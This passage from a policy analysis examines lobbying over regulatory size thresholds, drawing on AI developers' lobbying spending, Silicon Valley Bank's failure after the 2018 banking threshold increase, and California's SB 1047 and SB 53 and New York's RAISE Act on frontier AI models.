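| Q4 2025 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

Lobbying totals vary with what they include. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet.

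The best evidence for the prediction is from the first quarter of 2026, when the Pentagon dispute came to a head. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by 86 per cent and OpenAI's by 15 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists the dispute among Anthropic's lobbying topics. The June restriction came too late to affect second-quarter spending much. Anthropic's report for that quarter names the White House, Commerce and the Treasury among the offices it lobbied, and all three had a part in the restriction or the review.

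Anthropic's lobbying spending was already rising before the government had ruled on any of its models, growing ninefold between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports only one quarterly fall since the end of 2023. Fast-growing young companies hire lobbyists for many reasons. Alphabet had the largest dollar increase in the second quarter of 2026, although its models had drawn no public restriction. Issue One counted 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet that quarter, up from 88 the quarter before.

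The developers had many other reasons to lobby. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) pointed to the midterm elections and the two companies' planned stock-market debuts. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a government watchdog. Anthropic's second-quarter report covers bills on chip exports, children's safety, employment and military AI, as well as energy and health care. Lobbyists report one total for all these issues, so nobody can work out how much was spent on lobbying over Fable 5.

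POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the first full quarter after the June restriction. That was 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. All three had faced government decisions about their own products in 2026. Meta had faced no public restriction on its models, and its spending hardly changed, rising from $5.8 million in the same quarter a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

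The theory predicts that contrast, but it's not a clean test. The companies' own reports show that the same three had already increased their spending by 14 per cent in the second quarter. POGO evidently counts more than those reports do, since its figures imply about $6.1 million for that quarter, while the reports total $4.4 million. So growth may have sped up after June, or the two counts may not be comparable. Meta also started from a much larger budget.

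Meta's spending also understates its access. Issue One notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sits on the White House's AI advisory council with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen. The talks that restored Fable 5 may likewise have depended more on Anthropic's executives than on its registered lobbyists.

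## Bank size thresholds and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Nvidia and Anthropic lobbied over rulings on their own products. When a rule applies only above a certain size, companies can also lobby over the threshold. The best-documented case comes from US banking, where mid-sized banks spent years asking Congress to raise a $50 billion threshold. One of them was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mostly technology and life science companies. SVB failed less than five years after Congress raised the threshold.

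### The $50 billion line

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) to set stricter standards for every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. According to the Fed, the standards covered capital to absorb losses, liquid assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash when depositors withdraw money, stress tests of how the bank would cope in a crisis, and plans for winding it up if it failed.

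A bank's stake in such a size threshold depends mostly on how close the bank is to it. A bank with $45 billion in assets that grows by 10 per cent a year will cross $50 billion in its second year, while one with $5 billion will take about 24 years. A bank with $2 trillion gains nothing if the threshold rises to $250 billion.

Compliance costs are large enough to make lobbying worthwhile. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, which argues against fixed thresholds, cites research finding that crossing the $50 billion threshold added about $4.16 million a year to a bank's compliance costs, or almost $42 million over ten years, undiscounted. A bank that spent $500,000 on lobbying would break even if that raised its chance of escaping those costs by 1.2 percentage points. The stake was larger than compliance costs alone, because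 the rules could also make a bank hold more cash-like assets and lend less.

### Who asked for a higher number

SVB objected early to the Fed's standards for large banks. Its parent company, SVB Financial Group (2012), commented on the draft, and The Lever, an investigative news outlet, reports that the bank also warned Fed officials that rules for large banks would trickle down to smaller ones. In March 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, told the Senate Banking Committee in a written statement that SVB would soon reach $50 billion and that $250 billion was a more suitable threshold. He called the bank's activities low-risk and said the standards would "stifle our ability to provide credit to our clients".

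SVB spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying over the next three years, according to The Lever. It also added a former Treasury official to its board. In 2016 Becker held a fundraiser at his home for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who later voted for the change, and the bank's political action committee gave Warner's campaigns $10,000 over two elections. These facts show that the bank had access, but not that the money changed Warner's vote.

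In May 2015 SVB announced that 62 mid-size and regional banks had written in support of a bill by Richard Shelby, the Republican who chaired the committee (SVB, *Sixty-Two Mid-Size and Regional Banks Write in Support*, 2015). Raising a general threshold helps every bank between the old number and the new one, so the banks had reason to ask for it together.

The banks had a good argument. Kini (2015), a banking lawyer, told a House committee that nothing suggests a bank with $49 billion becomes a danger to the financial system when it reaches $51 billion, and that the threshold had stayed the same while the economy grew. At a March 2015 hearing, Shelby complained that the same law covered banks with $51 billion and banks with trillions (Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks* (2015)). The threshold did treat these banks alike, but the rules did so less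 in practice. Five days earlier, a Fed governor had explained to the committee how the Fed already varied its requirements with banks' size and activities (Tarullo (2015), in *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards to Bank Holding Companies*).

Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, also did not think regional banks were a systemic danger and wanted a bipartisan agreement on relief for them, according to *Senate Banking on the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks*, a summary by the financial industry association SIFMA.

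Congress passed the change in 2018 as part of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The Senate voted 67 to 31 and the House 258 to 159, and the law raised the main threshold to $250 billion in two stages (NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*). The Lever counted 50 Republicans and 17 Democrats in the Senate majority. Fortune (2023) reported that SVB had just passed $50 billion when President Trump signed the bill.

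Congress let the Fed decide which of the old rules to keep for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories, with the lightest requirements for the lowest category, which started at $100 billion. Better Markets, a campaign group for stricter financial rules, warned the Fed that its plan for this category "could be disastrous".

### The run on the bank

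SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. Most of the deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance, so depositors had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to about 85 per cent of deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. It had about $212 billion in assets, just under the threshold that Becker had asked for.

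Becker had told senators that SVB posed no systemic risk. But the failures of SVB and Signature Bank raised fears of runs on other banks, and officials guaranteed the uninsured deposits at the two failed banks. In *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the Congressional Research Service attributes the danger to contagion between banks.

### What the higher threshold changed

On 28 April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure. Staff who had not supervised SVB wrote it in under seven weeks, and they warned that they had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer review might reach other conclusions. They blamed the bank's managers, the Fed's supervisors, and the looser rules and supervisory policy that followed the 2018 law.

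The managers' role in the failure is the clearest. SVB breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off from 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing the assumptions in its model. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests.

Supervisors saw many of these problems but acted slowly. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Officials spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

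The effect of the thresholds is harder to isolate, partly because there were several. The old requirements that SVB escaped did not all start at $50 billion, as these comparisons from the Fed's review show.

| Duty | Old trigger | SVB under the old rules | SVB under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer supervision as a large bank | $50 billion | At least three years earlier | From 2021 |
| Stress test run by the Fed | $50 billion | Every year from 2020 | First due in 2024 |
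| Wind-up plan for the whole group | $50 billion | From July 2019 | None |
| Full liquidity ratio | $250 billion, or $10 billion of foreign exposure | Required | Not required |
| Counting unrealised losses on securities held for sale | $250 billion, or $10 billion of foreign exposure | Required | Optional, and SVB opted out |

Critics of the 2018 law tend to quote figures on the last two duties. The liquidity ratio divides a bank's liquid assets by the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress, and the full rule requires at least 100 per cent. The Fed calculated that SVB's ratio would have been 91 per cent in December 2022, about $8 billion short of the requirement, and 83 per cent in February 2023. The Yale Program on Financial Stability, working from public accounts, put the December figure at 75 per cent, according to Finadium. Counting unrealised losses would have cut the bank's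 main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent.

But SVB would have faced those two duties because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020, a trigger that the Fed's own 2019 rules removed. The Fed adds that SVB might have kept its exposure lower to avoid the duties. The missing $8 billion was only a fifth of what depositors withdrew in one day, so SVB would still have run out of cash if it had met the ratio exactly.

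The stronger argument is that, under the old $50 billion line, SVB would have had a larger supervisory team at least three years before it did, before most of the deposits arrived and while the bank could still have changed what it bought. The team grew from about 8 people to 20 when SVB became a large bank in the Fed's system in 2021. But earlier supervision might have been just as hesitant. Staff interviewed for the review described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal rule required it. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020.

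Several commentators deny that the 2018 law was a main cause. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* attributes the failure to inflation and the Fed's own tightening. A paper for Congress's Joint Economic Committee states its conclusion in its title, *Tailoring liquidity rules did not cause the failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (Russo (2023)). The Congressional Research Service reports an argument that ordinary rules for all banks were more likely to catch SVB's problems than the extra standards for large ones. If so, better supervision under existing powers could have been enough.

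Becker told the Senate that a "series of unprecedented events" had caused the bank to fail (Fox Business' *Former Silicon Valley Bank CEO blames failure on 'series of unprecedented events'* (2023)). He also pointed to the good ratings for liquidity and capital that the Fed gave SVB in August 2022, PYMNTS reported. That defence has some force as a criticism of the supervisors, but the Fed also rated the bank's governance deficient that month.

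The Fed concluded that the stricter requirements of the old rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient (RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023)).

The lobbying therefore fits corrosive capture only in part. The banks acted deliberately and got nearly the threshold they wanted, and the Fed found that the resulting rules were weaker for a bank like SVB. But Carpenter and Moss would also ask whether the lobbying caused an appreciable part of the change. The complaint about the fixed threshold was sound and both parties supported the change, so Congress might have raised the threshold without the lobbying, though perhaps not fivefold.

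### Staying just below the line

Companies that cannot get a threshold moved can avoid crossing it. Researchers can measure this by counting firms of each size, because an unusual cluster just below the threshold suggests that some have held back their growth. The size of the cluster also indicates how much the rule costs, because a bank will give up the profit from growing only if the rule would cost it more.

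Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, applied this method to Dodd-Frank's thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion. Using 19 years of banks' reports to regulators, they found banks clustered below both thresholds. Columbia Business School notes that the clusters did not exist before the law, or at sizes where no rule changed, such as $20 billion and $40 billion. The implied cost was 0.41 per cent of annual profit at the lower threshold and 0.52 per cent at the higher. For a $50 billion bank that earned 1 per cent on its assets, the higher figure would be $2.6 million a year, well below the costs banks claim.

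*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) also found that banks just under the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly than other banks. Under an older law on lending in local communities, banks similarly bunched below a much smaller threshold of $250 million from 1996 to 2004, but not before the rule changed (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022)).

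Size thresholds also keep firms small outside banking. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate a model of how large each firm would have grown without those laws. It estimates that the laws cost the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, which for a firm with 50 workers is slightly more than the pay of one extra employee. The harm extends beyond firms at the threshold, because productive firms that stay small leave workers in less productive ones.

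AI developers could respond in the same way to a compute threshold by keeping a training run just under it.

### Cliffs and steps

Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold was close to a cliff, a threshold at which many duties start at once. Rules can instead add duties in steps as a firm grows. The threshold cost a bank $42 million over ten years. If that cost came in four equal steps, the bank would have about $10 million at stake at each one. A $500,000 lobbying effort would then have to raise the bank's chance of avoiding a step by nearly 5 percentage points to break even, compared with 1.2 points for the single threshold.

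Graduated thresholds give firms less reason to lobby or stay small than a single cutoff does, but they create more cutoffs to argue about. In 2019, the Fed replaced its single cutoff with steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and higher. Clustering below $50 billion then decreased, while new clusters appeared just below $100 billion and $250 billion.

Size thresholds can also make rules slow to take effect and hard to follow. SVB hired consultants to work out which requirements would apply to it and when, and its supervisors spent considerable effort on the same question. The Fed phased in the requirements at each threshold over a long period to make the change less abrupt. SVB crossed $100 billion in assets in 2021 and failed before its first Fed stress test. The system was built for gradual growth and was too slow for a bank that tripled in size in two years.

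Some requirements can work with almost no size thresholds. A capital requirement can rise by a fraction of a percentage point for each extra billion dollars of assets, so that no bank gains much by stopping at a particular size. Stress tests are harder to scale because a bank either takes one or doesn't, though regulators can vary how often banks take them.

### The fight over thresholds in 2026

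By early 2026 the thresholds that the Fed set in 2019 had not changed. In February thirteen Republican senators asked the Fed and two other regulators to raise them once to catch up with the economy, then link them to its growth (Scott, Crapo, Rounds and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing*). They argued that the economy had grown by 49 per cent in dollar terms since 2019, so the $700 billion threshold should be about $1 trillion. They also complained of cliff effects and said that some banks held back growth to avoid them. The same adjustment would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $149 billion, still below SVB's size when it failed.

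Automatic indexing would remove one regular occasion for lobbying, since nobody would need to ask Congress to correct for growth. The one-time increase would still loosen the rules for identifiable banks. *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) lists American Express and the US arm of Deutsche Bank among the biggest beneficiaries. The largest banks, such as Bank of America, showed little enthusiasm when news of the Fed's plans emerged in September (Holloway, 2026, *Fed weighs raising bank oversight thresholds, Reuters reports*), unsurprisingly, since they would stay above most of the thresholds.

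Senator Katie Britt, who had signed the letter, was preparing a bill to index the thresholds (Williams (2026), *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). In October the Fed set out plans to raise the size at which tougher standards apply to banks (Berry (2026), *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that the Fed was still working on a proposal to update the dollar thresholds it alone controls and adjust them every five years (EconoTimes (2026), *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

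The Fed's 2026 capital proposals would also reverse part of the 2019 relief by making large banks count unrealised losses on securities in their capital, phased in over five years (FindKnowDo's *FRB Vice Chair for Supervision Outlines Proposals to Recalibrate Bank Capital Framework*). SVB had avoided this requirement, which mattered in its failure. The Fed is tightening it while preparing to raise the size threshold for other rules.

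## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Mid-sized banks fought mainly over the threshold that decided which rules applied to them. In California the main threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP, and AI companies fought over what would happen to developers above it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier models that used this threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

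### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The thresholds were lower for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as the developer of the resulting model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

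The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and publish a safety plan. The plan would have had to include tests for "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

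Under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk of their own models, without official approval before release, and answered for that judgement afterwards. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, plus damages. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to stop any violation, even before anyone was hurt.

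SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the AI industry and one for open-source developers. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the FLOP thresholds every year with the board's approval, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million test.

### Who changed the bill

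The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. The companies lobbying over the bill were therefore trying to influence rules for models they had not yet built.

| Change | Date | Who had pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
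| Training must also cost more than $100 million | By June 2024 | Critics who expected cheaper computing to bring in ordinary models |
| Exemption for models that developers certified as harmless removed | June 2024 | The committee, after the California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption unworkable |
| Shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | June 2024 | The Chamber and open-source developers |
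| Outside audits made compulsory | June 2024 | The committee |
| Separate Frontier Model Division removed | August 2024 | Anthropic |
| "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" of safety | August 2024 | The Chamber and AI developers |
| $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models | August 2024 | Start-ups and open-source developers |

The second change went against the Chamber's wishes. The draft had let a developer avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that its model would have no dangerous abilities. The Chamber complained that nobody could test a model that did not exist yet. The committee agreed and abolished the exemption, so every covered developer would have to comply.

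The audit rules changed again over the summer. In June the committee wanted developers to obtain an accredited auditor's certificate before release, starting in 2028. The final text brought audits forward to 2026 but no longer made release depend on them. The certificate would have been close to firm-by-firm approval by an auditor the developer had hired, so dropping it removed an opening for favours. The final text also no longer required developers and cluster operators to publish uniform prices, a rule that would mostly have helped smaller companies that buy access.

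Anthropic had the clearest influence. In July 2024 it wrote to Wiener offering support if he changed the bill, and he accepted several of its requests and credited the company. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although parts of it remained "concerning or ambiguous to us", as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

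OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, campaigned publicly against the bill, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter against it from founders. The Chamber gave the committee the opponents' best argument, that liability should rest with the person who sets out to do harm because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse.

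The campaign groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, also backed it. The committee defended the duties as the bare minimum, since they broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

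The hardest question was who should be responsible for open models after users modify them. The committee noted that 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), can begin to change how an OpenAI model behaves. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have been responsible for a modified copy unless someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the amount that triggered coverage. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across all modifications below that threshold. Meta had good reason to worry because it published its Llama models for others to build on.

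The final text reduced this exposure, perhaps by accident. It made the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left nobody responsible for copies fine-tuned for less, although the developer still had to plan for them in its safety tests.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions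 of large systems. He still wanted California to regulate AI, with rules based on evidence.

Newsom's reasons for the veto do not fit well with the law he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, adds a revenue test that spares smaller companies, and takes no account of where a system is used. If the threshold had been the main obstacle, SB 53 should have failed as well. The bigger difference between the bills is the burden they place on companies above the threshold. Newsom could answer that a narrow threshold does less harm in a disclosure law, which promises the public less, and that by 2025 he had the expert advice he had asked for.

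Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who criticised the veto, wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 kept those requirements.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. It came out in June 2025 and covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener already had a narrower whistleblower protection bill, which the Senate had passed 37 to 0, and in July he added reporting duties to it (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). The Assembly committee then added mandatory outside audits over the technology industry's objections (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over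 Tech Opposition* (2025)).

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 changes made since July "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, the Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. It narrowed most reportable incidents to those that had caused actual harm. It also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, and blocked cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk.

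| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training compute; lower test for fine-tuned models | More than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, tests, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports |
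| Liability | Damages for harm, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm |
| Enforcement | Attorney General; penalties of 10 to 30 per cent of training compute cost; court orders before harm | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| Regulator | Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; the state emergency office receives reports |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) still places some binding requirements on developers. A developer above the revenue threshold writes its own safety framework but can be fined for violating it. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which the public may never see. Any developer above 10^26 FLOP must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the penalty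 clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under it for failing to report.

Anthropic supported SB 53 outright. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, all opposed SB 1047. By September 2025 the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had softened their position and opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it. The committee warned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest cuts to the bill. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

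OpenAI had urged Newsom in August to treat companies with federal or European safety commitments as complying with California's rules. It got only a small part of this. For incident reporting alone, the emergency office may accept a federal standard in place of California's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. After Newsom signed, OpenAI welcomed the law's path towards a federal standard and Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to a state regulating how companies develop the technology.

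### Where the pressure fell

California's lobbying reports, like the federal ones, do not break down spending by bill, so changes to the bills' text are a better guide to what companies wanted. In both bills, lawmakers added or raised dollar amounts alongside the FLOP threshold, and these changes always benefited smaller companies. The provisions they cut back most would have let outsiders check a company's work or make it pay for harm.

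The smaller penalty probably mattered less than it seems. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the old $10 million maximum was 2 per cent of that revenue. An auditor with access to internal records could have cost the company more by finding violations that no one else would see.

The loss of the audits is the strongest candidate for corrosive capture. The committee had wanted them, the governor's report covered independent evaluation, and the Legislature recorded that it dropped them to satisfy opponents. That is better evidence of cause than the tariff or chip cases offer. It does not settle what the public interest required, because the audits would not have started until 2030 and Wiener may have had to choose between a law without them and another veto. Since the public still gained a disclosure law, this would at most be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

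### Why companies below the threshold joined in

Wiener defended SB 1047 by pointing out that its cost tests exempted most small start-ups. Probably few of the founders who opposed it expected to spend $100 million on a training run. The developers that expected to cross that threshold were OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which had an ordinary business interest in the outcome.

Many start-ups build products on models that larger companies release, and they would have lost a free input if Meta had responded to the risk of liability by keeping its models private. Start-ups that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would not have counted as developers under SB 1047, but the bill could not make Meta keep releasing its models. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in many such companies, so lobbying was worthwhile for them even if no single start-up would have paid for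 it.

A later bill supports this explanation. Wiener's SB 1074 would stop technology platforms worth at least $1 trillion, with at least 100 million monthly users, from favouring their own products. A California Legislature analysis lists Y Combinator as a sponsor and Google as an opponent. Y Combinator evidently does not object to rules for large companies as such, since it supported this bill to restrain the companies start-ups depend on. It had fought SB 1047, which might have made those companies less generous.

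Trade associations still opposed SB 53, even though it has no shutdown duty and no liability for modified copies, and so gives start-ups little to fear from their suppliers. Fear of a precedent may explain their opposition. For companies that operate across the country, one state's modest disclosure law matters mainly because other states may copy it or California may later add to it. The associations could also have been objecting to the paperwork for their largest members, and their positions alone are not enough to tell the two motives apart.

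### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large developers rather than particular models. It could cover, for example, a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current year. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

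They argue in part that training compute is a poor and increasingly outdated measure of danger. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when given more computing power to answer a question. The company also released a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate training data or to repeat part of a run that failed. SB 53 counts fine-tuning but does not mention either of these. A developer close to the threshold would have an incentive to leave both out, and a regulator could check only by auditing its training records.

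They also argue that some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run dozens of small models together. Rules for the company can cover all of these dangers. Such rules also avoid disputes over when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company can report on its activities at regular intervals. SB 53 requires regular reports on internal use, but its public reports still depend on the release of a new or "substantially modified" model. Each large developer's framework explains how the developer decides which modifications are substantial.

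Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, but say banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. SB 53 takes this approach by counting affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan have less to say about the objection that small companies may one day build dangerous models, and accept that rules for large developers would then be necessary but not enough.

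Revenue is easier to check than FLOP because companies already keep accounts that outsiders audit. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer knows in January whether it exceeds the revenue threshold. But revenue doesn't measure risk. A laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors and had nothing to sell would escape SB 53's main duties however powerful its models. A spending test would catch it, but someone would have to decide which salaries and computing bills counted as advanced AI research, and the company would make the first classification. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and FLOP thresholds, so a large company with a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP also escapes them.

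The revenue threshold attracted pressure at once, as shown by its increase from $100 million to $500 million before SB 53 passed. The increase may not exempt companies for long, since one whose revenue tripled each year would grow from the old threshold to the new one in about a year and a half. SB 53 also avoids the worst of the cliffs in bank regulation, because developers below the threshold already have some duties and the extra ones cost little compared with $500 million in sales. Developers therefore have little reason to hold back growth to avoid the extra duties.

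A spending threshold has a political drawback that Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss. They estimate that only five to ten US companies develop frontier models. With so few companies, a $1 billion threshold would come close to singling out individual firms, and each would know exactly how it would benefit from a higher one. Legislators could also set the threshold to catch a company they disliked. A general rule would then carry some of the risk of politicisation that comes with firm-specific decisions, although any change to the threshold would be visible to everyone.

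SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the emergency office's first summary of them is not due until 1 January 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the FLOP and revenue definitions, after hearing from industry, academics and open-source developers. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the FLOP threshold itself, but under SB 53 the department can only advise. Any change needs a new bill, which the trade associations can lobby against as they did SB 1047 and SB 53.

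## New York's RAISE Act, election money and federal preemption

In California, opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 mostly tried to change the text of the bills. After New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, companies and investors pressed the governor to rewrite it, and the industry's allies in Washington tried to override state AI laws. In August, several wealthy investors launched a fund to influence elections, which spent more than a quarter of its money opposing the RAISE Act's sponsor.

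### What the governor changed

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The Senate passed it on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, sign it, and leave the legislature to enact the changes the next year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on that basis on 19 December 2025 and signed the agreed changes on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

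The table compares the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as passed with the agreed rewrite, both published by the New York State Senate.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute; also smaller models trained from their outputs for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning |
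| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on compute for such models | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Theft of a model | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
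| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General and the state homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with the text of California's SB 53, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, a duty to describe safety measures in detail, and an office with broader authority than California's, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). But the rewrite narrowed the list of reportable incidents, so the 72-hour deadline applies to fewer events.

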